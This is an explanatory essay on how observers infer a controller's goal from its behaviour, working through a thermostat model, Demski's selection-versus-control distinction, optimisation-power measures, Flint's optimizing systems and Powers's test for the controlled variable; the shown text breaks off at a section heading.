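# Inferring a controller's goal from its behaviour

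## What a controller is, and the claim about its goal

A controller is a system that senses something and acts on its surroundings in response. Thermostats, autopilots and guided missiles are controllers, and so is a trained neural network that steers a robot arm. People usually describe these systems by their goals, saying that a thermostat is trying to keep the house warm or that a missile is trying to hit an aircraft. These descriptions normally come from an observer who has watched what the controller brings about and inferred its goal. Engineers, psychologists and machine learning researchers all make this inference, but by very different methods. It matters most for learned controllers, because their rule for acting came from training and no designer wrote it down or explained it in a manual.

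### The feedback loop

Most controllers work by negative feedback. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, opens with the standard example, a household furnace with a thermostat. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room temperature. The thermostat subtracts this reading from the reference value, which is the temperature the occupant has set on the dial. Engineers call the difference the error. The error controls the actuator, the part that can change the room temperature, which here is the furnace. Heat escapes through the walls and roof, faster on a cold day or when someone leaves a door open. This loss is the disturbance, an outside influence that would change the temperature if the controller did not act.

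The feedback is negative because the correction reduces the error. When the room is too cold, the furnace produces more heat, and as the error shrinks, it produces less. The loop is closed because the furnace changes the temperature that the sensor measures next. A boiler on a timer has no such loop, so it delivers the same heat in a mild week as in a freezing one. Engineers call this open-loop control.

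Cruise control shows how much a feedback loop can reduce the effect of a disturbance. In the Pearson chapter's simplified car, set to 65 miles per hour, a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 miles per hour if the throttle stays where it was. If the controller opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every mile per hour of shortfall, the same hill slows the car by only 5/101, or about 0.05 miles per hour. The controller responds to speed alone and has no sensor for hills, so it would oppose a headwind or a heavy trailer in the same way. Even on a level road, the car settles at about 64.4 miles per hour, because the controller opens the throttle only when the speed is below the setting.

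### A thermostat in numbers

Real thermostats mostly switch the furnace fully on and fully off, so the room cycles a little above and below the setting. A heater with smoothly varying output is easier to calculate with. Let T be the room temperature and T_out the outdoor temperature, both in °C, with time in hours. Let h be the heater's output, expressed as the rate at which it would warm the room if no heat escaped. The room then obeys

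dT/dt = −(T − T_out)/10 + h

The first term is the leak: a room 10 degrees warmer than the air outside loses 1 degree per hour. The heater follows

h = 1.9(20 − T)

This second equation is the control law, the rule that turns what a controller senses into what it does. In machine learning, this rule is called a policy. The reference value is 20. The factor 1.9 is the gain, so each degree of shortfall adds 1.9 °C per hour of heating.

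The room settles where the heater exactly replaces the heat that leaks out, which means dT/dt = 0. Putting the control law into the first equation gives (T − T_out)/10 = 1.9(20 − T). Multiplying by 10 gives T − T_out = 380 − 19T, hence 20T = 380 + T_out, and finally

T = 19 + T_out/20

For comparison, suppose that the heater jams at 1.9 °C per hour, which is what the control law would deliver with the outdoors at freezing point. The room then settles at T_out + 19. As the weather moves slowly from −10 to 10 °C, the two cases come apart:

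| Outdoors | Room with feedback | Heater output with feedback | Room with heater stuck at 1.9 °C per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 18.5 °C | 2.85 °C per hour | 9 °C |
| 0 °C | 19 °C | 1.9 °C per hour | 19 °C |
| 10 °C | 19.5 °C | 0.95 °C per hour | 29 °C |

Feedback keeps the room between 18.5 and 19.5 °C, a range of 1 °C, whereas with the stuck heater the temperature ranges over 20 °C, from 9 to 29 °C. This 20-fold difference follows from a formula that Boyd derives for a heated plate in *Feedback control systems*, a Stanford lecture. When the correction is proportional to the error, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + αk, where k is the gain and α is the rise in settled temperature that one unit of heating produces. Here α is 10 and k is 1.9, so the divisor is 20. A larger gain would narrow the range further, but in real systems with delays, too much gain makes the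 loop unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because the volume is too high.

These settled values describe the room only if the weather changes slowly enough for the room to keep up. With feedback, it keeps up easily. If an open window cools the room to 2 degrees below its settled temperature, the gap is only about 0.3 degrees an hour after the window is shut. With the stuck heater, the gap would still be about 1.8 degrees, so the range from 9 to 29 °C applies to weather that changes over days and weeks.

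The dial is set to 20, but the room does not reach 20 in any of these conditions. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to another control textbook, explains in its summary of feedback that a proportional correction alone does not force the error to zero. At exactly 20 °C this control law switches the heater off, and an unheated room cannot stay at 20 while the air outside is colder. Adding integral action, a term that sums past errors, would remove the gap. Without it, an owner who wants 20 °C on a freezing day has to turn the dial to about 21. With the dial at 20, an observer with only an indoor thermometer would put the target at about 19. Someone might therefore give 19, 20 or 21 as the thermostat's goal, even though the device has only one sensor and a one-line rule.

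### Selection and control

The thermostat does not heat the room to several temperatures, score each and keep the best. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguished processes that try out options in this way from those that, like the thermostat, do not. Writers on AI had been calling both optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objected that a "space of possibilities" can be of two quite different types.

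A selection process can try the possibilities directly. Demski's model case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate (a set of weights for a neural network, say) and receives a score for it. A bad candidate wastes only computing time and does not make the next one worse, and only the final output matters. A controller, however, takes a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and moves its fins, and each movement changes where the missile is and what it can still do. It never flies the other possible trajectories, so an observer who calls its target small is making a comparison with flights that did not happen.

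This makes a controller's success harder to measure. For a selection process, the options and the scoring function are both given, so anyone can compare the chosen option with one drawn at random. For a controller, the observer has to choose a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, which is itself contentious, and a standard for scoring the result. The controller need not contain any such standard. Demski wrote that its utility "may have to be inferred", or that one can treat the utility function as a free parameter and measure the controller against any number of utility functions, none of which is the correct one.

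One of Demski's examples is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both. Actual thermostats represent the target temperature explicitly, but Demski pointed out that similar devices don't have to. For example, the rule in the model above, 1.9(20 − T), is the same as 38 − 1.9T, and a circuit built to compute the second expression doesn't store the number 20. He compared plants to very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, and no part of a plant appears to represent a target. A guided missile may also have a simple model of the location of the object it is chasing, but it probably steers by a formula and doesn't compare alternative plans, though Demski was not sure how real missiles work.

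Demski was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an essay from the same year. It reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that internally represent an objective (a function that scores outcomes or actions) and search through options for one that scores well on it. That definition correctly excludes the bottle cap, but it also excludes the plant and probably the missile. Demski thought a system could be recognisably like an agent without doing this kind of search.

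A chess program does both control and selection, in Demski's terms. It is a controller because it has to play each game well, cannot take a move back, and changes the position it will face next with every move. It uses selection to choose each move, examining many continuations and evaluating them separately. Demski described this combination as common, since the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search is good if it finds the best option according to the program's model of the game, while the controller is good if it wins actual games.

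Chess has become a less clear-cut example since 2019. The strongest engines still search, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) counts Stockfish 17, which relies on classical tree search, among them. But in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, and it reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans with no explicit search. Their player still selects among moves, because it scores every legal move in the current position and plays the highest. They also tested the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, which outputs its move preferences directly. In their tournament, the network alone was rated 2292, compared with 2858 for the full engine with search.

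The inside of the network makes it less clear that this chess player is all control. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's policy network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation behind different candidate moves in the same position and finds that it runs largely in parallel. It is debatable whether this amounts to search in Demski's sense, but nobody built it in, and the record of moves would not have revealed it.

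Demski did not claim a sharp boundary between selection and control. He discussed the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. As in selection, the options stay available and none gets worse for having been tried, but every payout is real, so he counted the problem as control. By the end of the essay he was inclined to treat selection and control as two kinds of analysis that can be applied to the same object, though he admitted that he was still somewhat confused. This later view seems better. It fits the chess program easily, and an observer of a controller still has outcomes to look at but no scores for them.

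### The claim

Demski put the consequence more bluntly in a comment on a post by David Manheim, which applied the distinction to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Demski wrote that a control system "is all anthropomorphism". In his view, we see it steer the world into a narrow range of outcomes and conclude that this is what it is "trying" to do. He also doubted whether a controller has any true objective to compare a proxy with, but he called the whole comment vague and said he only weakly endorsed it.

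For the thermostat, the inference he describes would be that it is trying to keep the room at about 19 °C, because the room stayed between 18.5 and 19.5 °C through a winter in which a fixed heater would have let the temperature range from 9 to 29 °C. Going from that measurement to a claim about the thermostat's goal involves three questions that need different evidence: whether the controller has a goal at all, which goal it has, and whether that goal is the one somebody intended.

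A narrow range of outcomes is not enough to show that a system has a goal. The bottle cap produces a very narrow range of outcomes for the water. A deep cellar stays at nearly the same temperature all year because the ground around it warms and cools slowly, and nobody supposes that the cellar is trying to do anything. The thermostat does have a loop that opposes disturbances, but a sceptic can reply that h = 1.9(20 − T) already predicts everything the heater will do, and that the word "goal" adds nothing.

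Suppose the observer attributes a goal to the thermostat anyway. Holding the room at 20 °C fits the record if the device is imperfect. Holding it near 19 °C fits somewhat better, and keeping the sensor at a certain temperature or keeping the water pipes from freezing fits equally well. These are all candidate goals, meaning goals that fit the behaviour observed so far. The observer could not choose between them using a longer log of the same mild and cold days.

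What somebody intended a controller to do depends on people as well as the device. A thermostat set to 68 °F beside a fire can keep its own corner at that temperature while someone in the study sits in the cold. One of the textbook's authors reports that this happens to him whenever dinner is in the oven on the other side of the thermostat's wall. The Pearson chapter also repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Anyone watching the employee could have identified his goal correctly, but would still have had to ask the supervisor what the instruction was for.

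## Measuring how narrow the steered outcomes are

An observer who has only a record of outcomes needs a rule for telling steering from mere regularity. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed an early and influential yes-or-no rule. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Later writers tried to measure steering numerically, and the result depends heavily on what the observer chooses to compare the record with.

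### Purpose defined by behaviour

The three authors deliberately ignored the object's internals and considered only its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it). They called behaviour active when the object supplies the energy for it and passive when the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event.

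A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. The definition excludes a clock, whose movement is orderly but leads to no particular final condition, and a gun, which someone can fire at random as easily as at a target. A roulette wheel is the paper's example of a machine designed for purposelessness. The definition suits a torpedo better than a thermostat, which has no separate object to reach and keeps working after the room is warm.

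They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is controlled, while it is under way, by the remaining error. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it ends before any signal from the eye could reach the muscles. They still thought that purposeful behaviour needed some signal from the goal at some time. They admitted that their definition of purpose was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

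The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought the definitions covered too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, he observed that if behaviour is any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the definitions left "correlation" unexplained, and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a great many end states count as goals. For example, a car that runs out of petrol beside a lamp post has burned its own fuel to reach a final condition in a definite spatial relation to the lamp post. Only the requirement of a signal from the goal excludes this case, because no signal from the lamp post corrected the car's path.

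The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's comments with a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. They gave the example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, of a car chasing a man, controlled by either a human driver or a mechanism. If the two chases look the same from outside, a definition of purpose based on behaviour has to give both cars the same purpose. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only people can have purposes, but it does not deal with the lamp post.

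They also distinguished a machine's purpose from its designer's. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reports their point that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer never intended this.

The definition has a different problem when the goal object is missing. Tugby recounts an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler: a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. There may be no mouse for the crouching to be correlated with, and no success for the observer to record. The crouch also fits the goal of catching a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Appealing to the cat's intentions would settle the matter, but the definition would then explain one purposive notion with another.

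Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback, which overshoots by more each time it corrects itself and finally misses the light. They compared it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. The machine's outcomes are not narrow, yet it is hard to describe what went wrong without mentioning the light.

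The usual reply, which Tugby finds in Andrew Woodfield's work, defines the goal by what would have happened. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have pursued it. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this reply either have counterexamples or become vacuous. The reply also creates a practical problem for an observer, because a log of a cat at an empty hole contains no information about what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared.

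### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which he proposed in 2008, turns the size of the target into a number. The observer ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, finds what share of the baseline outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, and takes the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of baseline outcomes at least as good as the outcome reached)

The baseline is the spread of outcomes the observer assumes would occur if the controller did not steer. The result is in bits, and each additional bit means the share of baseline outcomes at least as good as the actual one is half as large. An outcome in the best quarter scores 2 bits, and one in the best thousandth scores about 10.

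Suppose the observer ranks temperatures by how close they are to 19 °C. The thermostat from the previous section kept the room between 18.5 and 19.5 °C. Even when the room was at the edge of that band, only temperatures within the band were at least as good as the one reached. If all temperatures in the baseline range are equally likely, the share is the fraction of that range inside the band.

| Baseline | Room temperature | Share inside the band | Optimisation power |
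|---|---|---|---|
| Heater stuck at 1.9 °C per hour | 9 to 29 °C | 1/20 | 4.3 bits |
| Someone adjusting the heater by hand | 15 to 23 °C | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| No heating | −10 to 10 °C | 0 | unbounded |

All of these figures require a ranking of the temperatures. Suppose the observer ranks them by closeness to 20 °C, the dial setting, and keeps the stuck heater as the baseline. When the room is at 18.5 °C, everything from 18.5 to 21.5 °C is at least as good, which is 3 degrees out of 20, so the score falls to 2.7 bits. If the candidate goal is to keep the water pipes from freezing, all the baseline temperatures are equally good and the thermostat scores 0 bits. With an unheated house as the baseline, where half the temperatures are below 0 °C, the thermostat scores 1 bit for the same goal.

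An observer can't discover a controller's goal just by trying many rankings and keeping the one with the highest score, because any outcome can score well under a ranking chosen afterwards. When a roulette ball lands on 17, for example, an observer who then ranks 17 above the other 36 numbers can give the wheel 5.2 bits, more than the thermostat scored against the stuck heater. On the next spin, the same ranking will probably give the wheel 0 bits, whereas the thermostat will score its 4.3 bits again next winter. Repeating the test therefore distinguishes the wheel from the thermostat, but the observer still has to supply a candidate goal. *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, an unfinished post that develops measures of this type, leaves the inference of a target to future work.

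Another option is to drop the ranking and measure only the narrowing. A reader suggested this in the discussion below *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a post on Yudkowsky's proposal. The reader's example was a neural network whose weights start in a broad distribution and end in a narrower one after training. The thermostat narrows the range from 20 degrees to 1, which again gives 4.3 bits. The post's author replied that the entropy of a distribution is not comparable with Yudkowsky's quantity, and the two can easily differ. A faulty thermostat that held the room between 27 and 28 °C would also score 4.3 bits on narrowing, but it would score less than half a bit on Yudkowsky's measure when compared against the stuck heater, with 19 °C as the candidate goal.

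The post's main objection is that Yudkowsky's measure fits selection better than control. In the simplest picture, n bits of optimisation means drawing 2ⁿ points at random and choosing the highest-scoring one. Real optimisation algorithms seldom work like this. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a solution in the direction that improves it, so it searches one neighbourhood closely and never ranks the whole space. It can locate a good point very precisely but miss a far better region elsewhere, and the post's author did not know how to express this in bits.

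### The choice of baseline

A controller takes only one path, as Demski observed, so the observer has to judge what would have happened otherwise. The thermostat has three scores because the table uses three baselines, each a different judgement about how the winter would have gone. The choice of baseline depends on the observer's purpose. A landlord considering replacing a manual valve would compare the thermostat with hand control, while an engineer who wants to know what feedback adds to the same heater would compare it with a jammed thermostat.

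The unbounded figure is the least informative of the three. The stuck heater would also have an unbounded score on a day at freezing point, when it too brings the room to 19 °C, so this baseline cannot distinguish feedback from heating without feedback. The score is unbounded because the observer treated 19 °C as impossible without heating. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance would reduce it to about 20 bits, but those bits would mostly measure how unlikely the observer considers freak weather.

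The result also depends on the choice to treat baseline outcomes as equally likely. If the outdoor temperature stayed within half a degree of freezing for half the winter, the stuck heater would keep the room in the band for that time, and the thermostat would narrow the outcomes by only 1 bit.

The result also depends on how finely the scale is divided. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* points out that a list of preferences over states depends on how many states there are, which is awkward for continuous quantities. On a thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree, the range from 9 to 29 °C contains about 200 readings, so a reading of exactly 19.0 counts as about 7.6 bits. If the thermometer read in hundredths, a reading of exactly 19.00 would count as about 11 bits, even though the room would be no better controlled.

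The toolbox draft suggests using the system's default behaviour as the baseline. The observer averages the optimisation over many starting conditions and measures how far a particular run departs from that average. This helps with systems that drift towards good outcomes anyway. But if every starting condition includes a working thermostat, the average already contains the thermostat's contribution, and subtracting it removes most of that contribution from the measurement. To measure it, the observer has to include rooms where the thermostat is missing or jammed, and has to decide how many of them to include.

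### Basins and small targets

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint tries to define optimization without relying on either the ranking or the improbable outcome. He considers the whole physical system, including both what steers and what is steered. He calls it an optimizing system if it tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when perturbed on the way.

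His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate mid-run, the program still converges to the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or produce a wrong result. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls overnight, builders working from a blueprint will replace them. Billiard balls in motion don't recover in this way, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, since a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

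The thermostat passes this test because it returns the room to a narrow temperature band from a wide range of starting temperatures, and does so again after someone opens and shuts a window. The observer doesn't need to estimate how likely the room was to reach 19 °C without the thermostat.

Flint requires the target set to be small relative to the basin, but there is no agreed way to measure the size of either. A target set that omitted just one of the basin's configurations would literally be smaller. For the room, the ratio depends on how extreme a temperature the observer includes in the basin. Counting arrangements of atoms, as Flint does for his tree, does not solve the problem. By Liouville's theorem, an isolated classical system preserves the volume of any set of exact microscopic states as it evolves, so the set of states a whole basin evolves into cannot be smaller than the basin.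 The target looks small only in a coarser description that the observer has chosen, such as room temperature.

Flint partly answers this by treating optimisation as a matter of degree. He considers the whole universe, which tends towards maximum disorder. Almost all its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. Flint says the universe is not an optimizing system, then adds that it might be more accurate to call it an "extremely weak" one. This is a reasonable reply to someone who demands a sharp threshold, but it does not provide a measure for comparing degrees of optimisation.

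Robustness is similarly hard to measure. The toolbox draft proposes a test in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The experimenter would flip each cell around a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting small moving patterns called gliders, and count the gliders after 1,000 generations. The author expected most flips to either destroy the gun or make no difference, but had not run the test. In physical systems, the perturbations do not share a unit, so nobody can say how large a change in a particle's momentum equals a given change in its position.

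A critical review published with Flint's essay argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin will reach the target by definition, and that the rest is the standard concept of an attractor from dynamical systems theory. Flint himself had acknowledged the connection.

### Passive stability

If the definition just describes an attractor, it will include things that nobody regards as controllers. A marble in a bowl has a basin (the whole bowl) and a small target (the bottom), and it recovers from pushes. Flint accepts this result and describes a ball in a valley as weakly optimizing. A robot whose goal was to get the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, so the system with the robot would recover from more kinds of perturbation.

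A cellar that stays near 12 °C all year is a harder case. Suppose its temperature stays between 11.5 and 12.5 °C while a garden shed ranges from 2 to 22 °C. With the shed as the baseline and 12 °C as the candidate goal, the cellar scores 4.3 bits, the same as the thermostat scored against the stuck heater. It also meets Flint's definition. If someone leaves the door open on a freezing day, the air cools, and after they shut the door, the walls warm the air again. The walls deliver heat roughly in proportion to 12 − T, where T is the air temperature, and the thermostat's control law has the same form.

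Flint describes one property that does separate the thermostat from the cellar. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target without making it less robust. A small turn of the thermostat's dial changes the temperature of the whole room, whereas changing the cellar's 12 °C would mean warming a great deal of earth. But Flint uses retargetability to describe optimizing systems and does not require it, and a thermostat with a fixed dial would still control the room's temperature.

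Philosophers faced the problem of the marble long before Flint did. They described goal-directed systems as plastic, meaning that they reach the same state from different starting points, and persistent, meaning that they compensate for disturbances. Marbles and pendulums pass both tests, which Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Ernest Nagel, who defended this approach, admitted that it would apply to almost every process without a further condition, so he added that independent variables must govern the system.

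Bedau tried several readings of this condition. Requiring two independent variables of any kind excludes a simple pendulum but allows a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum but allows a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the steel bob, but it also excludes the body's regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it without coordination, each responding only to the concentration.

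Nagel's later version appealed to how the system is built. When someone disconnects a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. The balance between disturbance and correction therefore comes from the arrangement of the parts as well as from the laws of nature. Bedau replied that a bowl is an arrangement too, and that if someone smashes it, the marble no longer returns to the bottom. He concluded that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

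The energy condition from 1943 excludes the marble more directly, since a marble that rolls back has only the energy the push gave it. The condition is harder to apply to the cellar, because the surrounding earth stores heat in summer and releases it in winter, and Rosenblueth and colleagues counted stored energy as the object's own. They also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird uses energy from the air, even though a bird that circles in a rising current is steering.

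Unlike the cellar, the thermostat has a sensor. If someone holds ice against the sensor, the heater turns up and the room gets hotter, whereas ice held against the cellar wall makes the cellar slightly colder.

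## Finding the controlled variable by disturbing the system

Holding ice against a thermostat's sensor is a small experiment, and its result wouldn't appear in a log of the same house through an ordinary winter. An observer who only watches has to reason from correlations between the recorded quantities. A working controller makes these correlations very misleading, because it removes most of the variation that would show what affects what.

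### Correlations in a controlled system

If the weather stays the same, each additional unit of heating warms the room by 10 °C. A log of the thermostat's settled states shows the opposite relationship, because the heater works hardest in the coldest weather, when the room is also at its coldest. All the points lie on one falling line, with a correlation of −1, and the room is about half a degree colder for each additional unit of heating. This line is the control law, h = 1.9(20 − T), but an observer who knows nothing about heating and mistakes it for the effect of the heater would conclude that the heater cools the room. A log of the heat from the cellar's walls would show the same falling line.

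Better control would make the correlation between the heater's output and the room temperature disappear. If integral action returned the room to 20 °C whatever the weather, the heater's output would still vary widely but the room temperature would not. The temperature record would vary only because of the thermometer's small errors, so the heater would appear to have no effect.

Economists know this problem as "Milton Friedman's thermostat". Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat. From 1988 to 1997, as money changed hands faster, the Federal Reserve held monetary growth to 3.2% a year. When the trend reversed, it raised monetary growth to 7.5%, and inflation stayed fairly low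 and stable throughout. Friedman's article doesn't discuss correlations. Nick Rowe drew the lesson about them in a blog post, which The American Prospect quoted at length. Rowe imagined a passenger who knows nothing about cars, watching a skilled driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The speed doesn't change as the pedal moves and the road rises and falls, so the passenger decides that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. Regressing speed on both doesn't help, because the pedal's position and the road's slope are perfectly correlated. Watching a clumsy driver doesn't help either, because the changes in speed then reflect the driver's misjudgements.

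In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple version of this. An integrating controller held a variable near zero for 1,000 seconds against a random disturbance that changed slowly compared with the controller's response.

| Pair of quantities | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
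| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway regarded any correlation below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, two variables are uncorrelated when one directly affects the other, even though variables with no direct effect on each other are almost perfectly correlated.

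The zero between output and controlled variable has a short proof. An integrating controller's output is a running total of past errors, so the current error is proportional to the output's rate of change. Write x for the output and x′ for its rate of change. Between times a and b, the average of x times x′ is

(x(b)² − x(a)²) / 2(b − a)

If the output ends where it began, this and the average of x′ are both zero, so the correlation is zero too. Intuitively, the output passes through each level as often on the way up as on the way down, so its level doesn't predict its direction.

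Neither longer records nor measuring most of the disturbance solves the problem. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the controlled variable was the output plus the disturbance, and the observer could measure the influences that made up 90% of the disturbance's variance. The output plus the measured part of the disturbance had a correlation of only 0.132 with the controlled variable, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the fluctuations left in the controlled variable. Many methods for finding causes in observational data assume that a causal link produces a correlation, an assumption called faithfulness. Kennaway argues that control systems routinely violate it because they cancel the effects of disturbances.

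Deliberately varying a disturbance and recording the response can also mislead. In the thermostat model, each degree of warming outdoors reduces the heater's output by 0.095 °C per hour. Making the thermostat ten times as sensitive would raise this figure only to 0.0995, while doubling the rate at which the house leaks heat would raise it to 0.18. An experimenter who plotted heater output against outdoor temperature would therefore learn much more about the house's heat loss than about the thermostat. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, gives the example of a cyclist who has to brake with a different force on a wet road. The cyclist seems to have become more responsive to pedestrians, but only the road has changed. Psychologists who work on control call this the behavioural illusion.

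### Powers's test

William Powers and his colleagues developed perceptual control theory from the 1950s onwards, and Powers set it out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). According to the theory, organisms act to keep their perceptions near internal reference values, making whatever movements the circumstances require. A driver, for instance, controls the perceived distance between the car and the middle line by turning the wheel by different amounts in different winds.

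Much of the evidence comes from tracking tasks, in which a participant moves a handle to keep a cursor on a target while an invisible disturbance also moves the cursor. Marken reports that Powers found almost no correlation between the cursor and the handle, the only two variables the participant could use, but a correlation of about −0.99 between the handle and the disturbance. Marken then gave the same participant the same disturbance on two trials. The handle movements were nearly identical, but the cursor movements were not highly correlated. Marken concluded that the cursor was not causing the handle movements in the ordinary stimulus-response sense. Kennaway's explanation, that the cursor's position does drive the hand but the correlation fails to show it, seems easier to accept.

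Powers's method for finding what a system controls is called the Test for the Controlled Variable. As Marken and Kennaway describe it, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how far some disturbance would move this variable if the system did nothing to oppose it.
3. Apply the disturbance, keeping it small and slow enough for the system to handle.
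4. Compare the actual movement with the prediction. If they are about the same, reject the guess.
5. If the variable moved much less than predicted, look for the action that opposed the disturbance.
6. Revise the guess and repeat, choosing disturbances that would affect rival variables differently.

In Marken's example, the experimenter guesses that a beaver building a dam is controlling the sound of running water and wants silence. To test this, the experimenter plays the sound through a loudspeaker. If the noise at the beaver's ears stays loud, the guess is wrong. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the guess has not been ruled out. Marken would continue testing until every disturbance that should affect the variable had little or no effect, and would still call the conclusion tentative. The example is partly hypothetical, because as of 2009 nobody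 had systematically carried out the test on dam building.

The second step requires a baseline, which was the contentious part of measuring steering from a record. An experimenter is in a better position than a passive observer because the experimenter can often produce the baseline. For the thermostat, the experimenter can jam the heater and apply the same disturbance again.

Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, an online tracking demonstration, turns the comparison into a number:

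stability = expected variation / observed variation

Expected variation is how much the variable would have varied if the person had done nothing, and observed variation is how much it did vary. A value of 1 means no control, and a value far above 1 means good control. In the earlier winter example, the room temperature scores 20 if the observer measures variation by range, but 400 if the observer uses variance. Two stability figures are therefore comparable only if both use the same measure of spread.

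The stability measure can be calculated without knowing the reference value. In the demonstration, a participant can deliberately keep the cursor about an inch to the right of the target. The average error is then large, as if control were poor, but stability is also high because the cursor hardly moves from that position. Stability therefore helps establish which quantity the thermostat is holding steady, but not whether it is set to 19 or 20 °C.

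### A lamp beside the sensor

Weather changes the room's air temperature and the thermostat's sensor reading by the same amount, so both have a stability of 20 in a record of ordinary days. Putting a lamp close to the sensor can show which one the thermostat controls, because the lamp warms the sensor more than the rest of the room.

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and 19 °C in the room, and someone switches on a small lamp that warms the sensor by 5 °C but barely warms the rest of the room. The sensor now reads T + 5, so the control law delivers h = 1.9(20 − T − 5), or 1.9(15 − T). The room's temperature settles where this heat equals the heat leaking out, T/10. Multiplying both sides by 10 gives T = 285 − 19T, so T = 14.25.

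| | Before the lamp | Lamp on, heater jammed at 1.9 °C per hour | Lamp on, thermostat working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 19 °C | 24 °C | 19.25 °C |
| Room temperature | 19 °C | 19 °C | 14.25 °C |
| Heater output | 1.9 °C per hour | 1.9 °C per hour | 1.425 °C per hour |

Without control, the lamp would have raised the thermostat's reading by 5 °C, but with control the reading rose by 0.25 °C, a twentieth as much. The room temperature would not have changed without control, but it fell by 4.75 °C, so the thermostat caused the whole change. The thermostat therefore controls the reading and not the room temperature. Whether this makes the reading a proxy depends on what one takes the true objective to be. Kennaway gives the same example with a candle.

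The experimenter has to wait for this result. When the lamp comes on, the reading jumps to 24 °C and the heater switches off, because it cannot cool the room. The room then cools for about 2.4 hours, until it reaches 15 °C and the reading is back at 20 °C. The heater then starts again, and the room settles near 14.25 °C over the next couple of hours. Someone who checked ten minutes after switching on the lamp would see a reading of about 23.7 °C and might reject the correct guess.

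Similar experiments eliminate other candidate goals. If someone packs ice around a water pipe far from the sensor, the pipe may freeze while the heater's output hardly changes, so the thermostat is not controlling the pipe's temperature. The cellar needs a different check, because its temperature also varies less than an observer would expect from the temperature outside. The cellar has no sensor to replace, but in the room an experimenter can replace the thermostat's sensor with a component that always reads 19 °C. The heater then stays at 1.9 °C per hour, and the room's temperature again ranges over 20 degrees with the weather.

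### Tests on people

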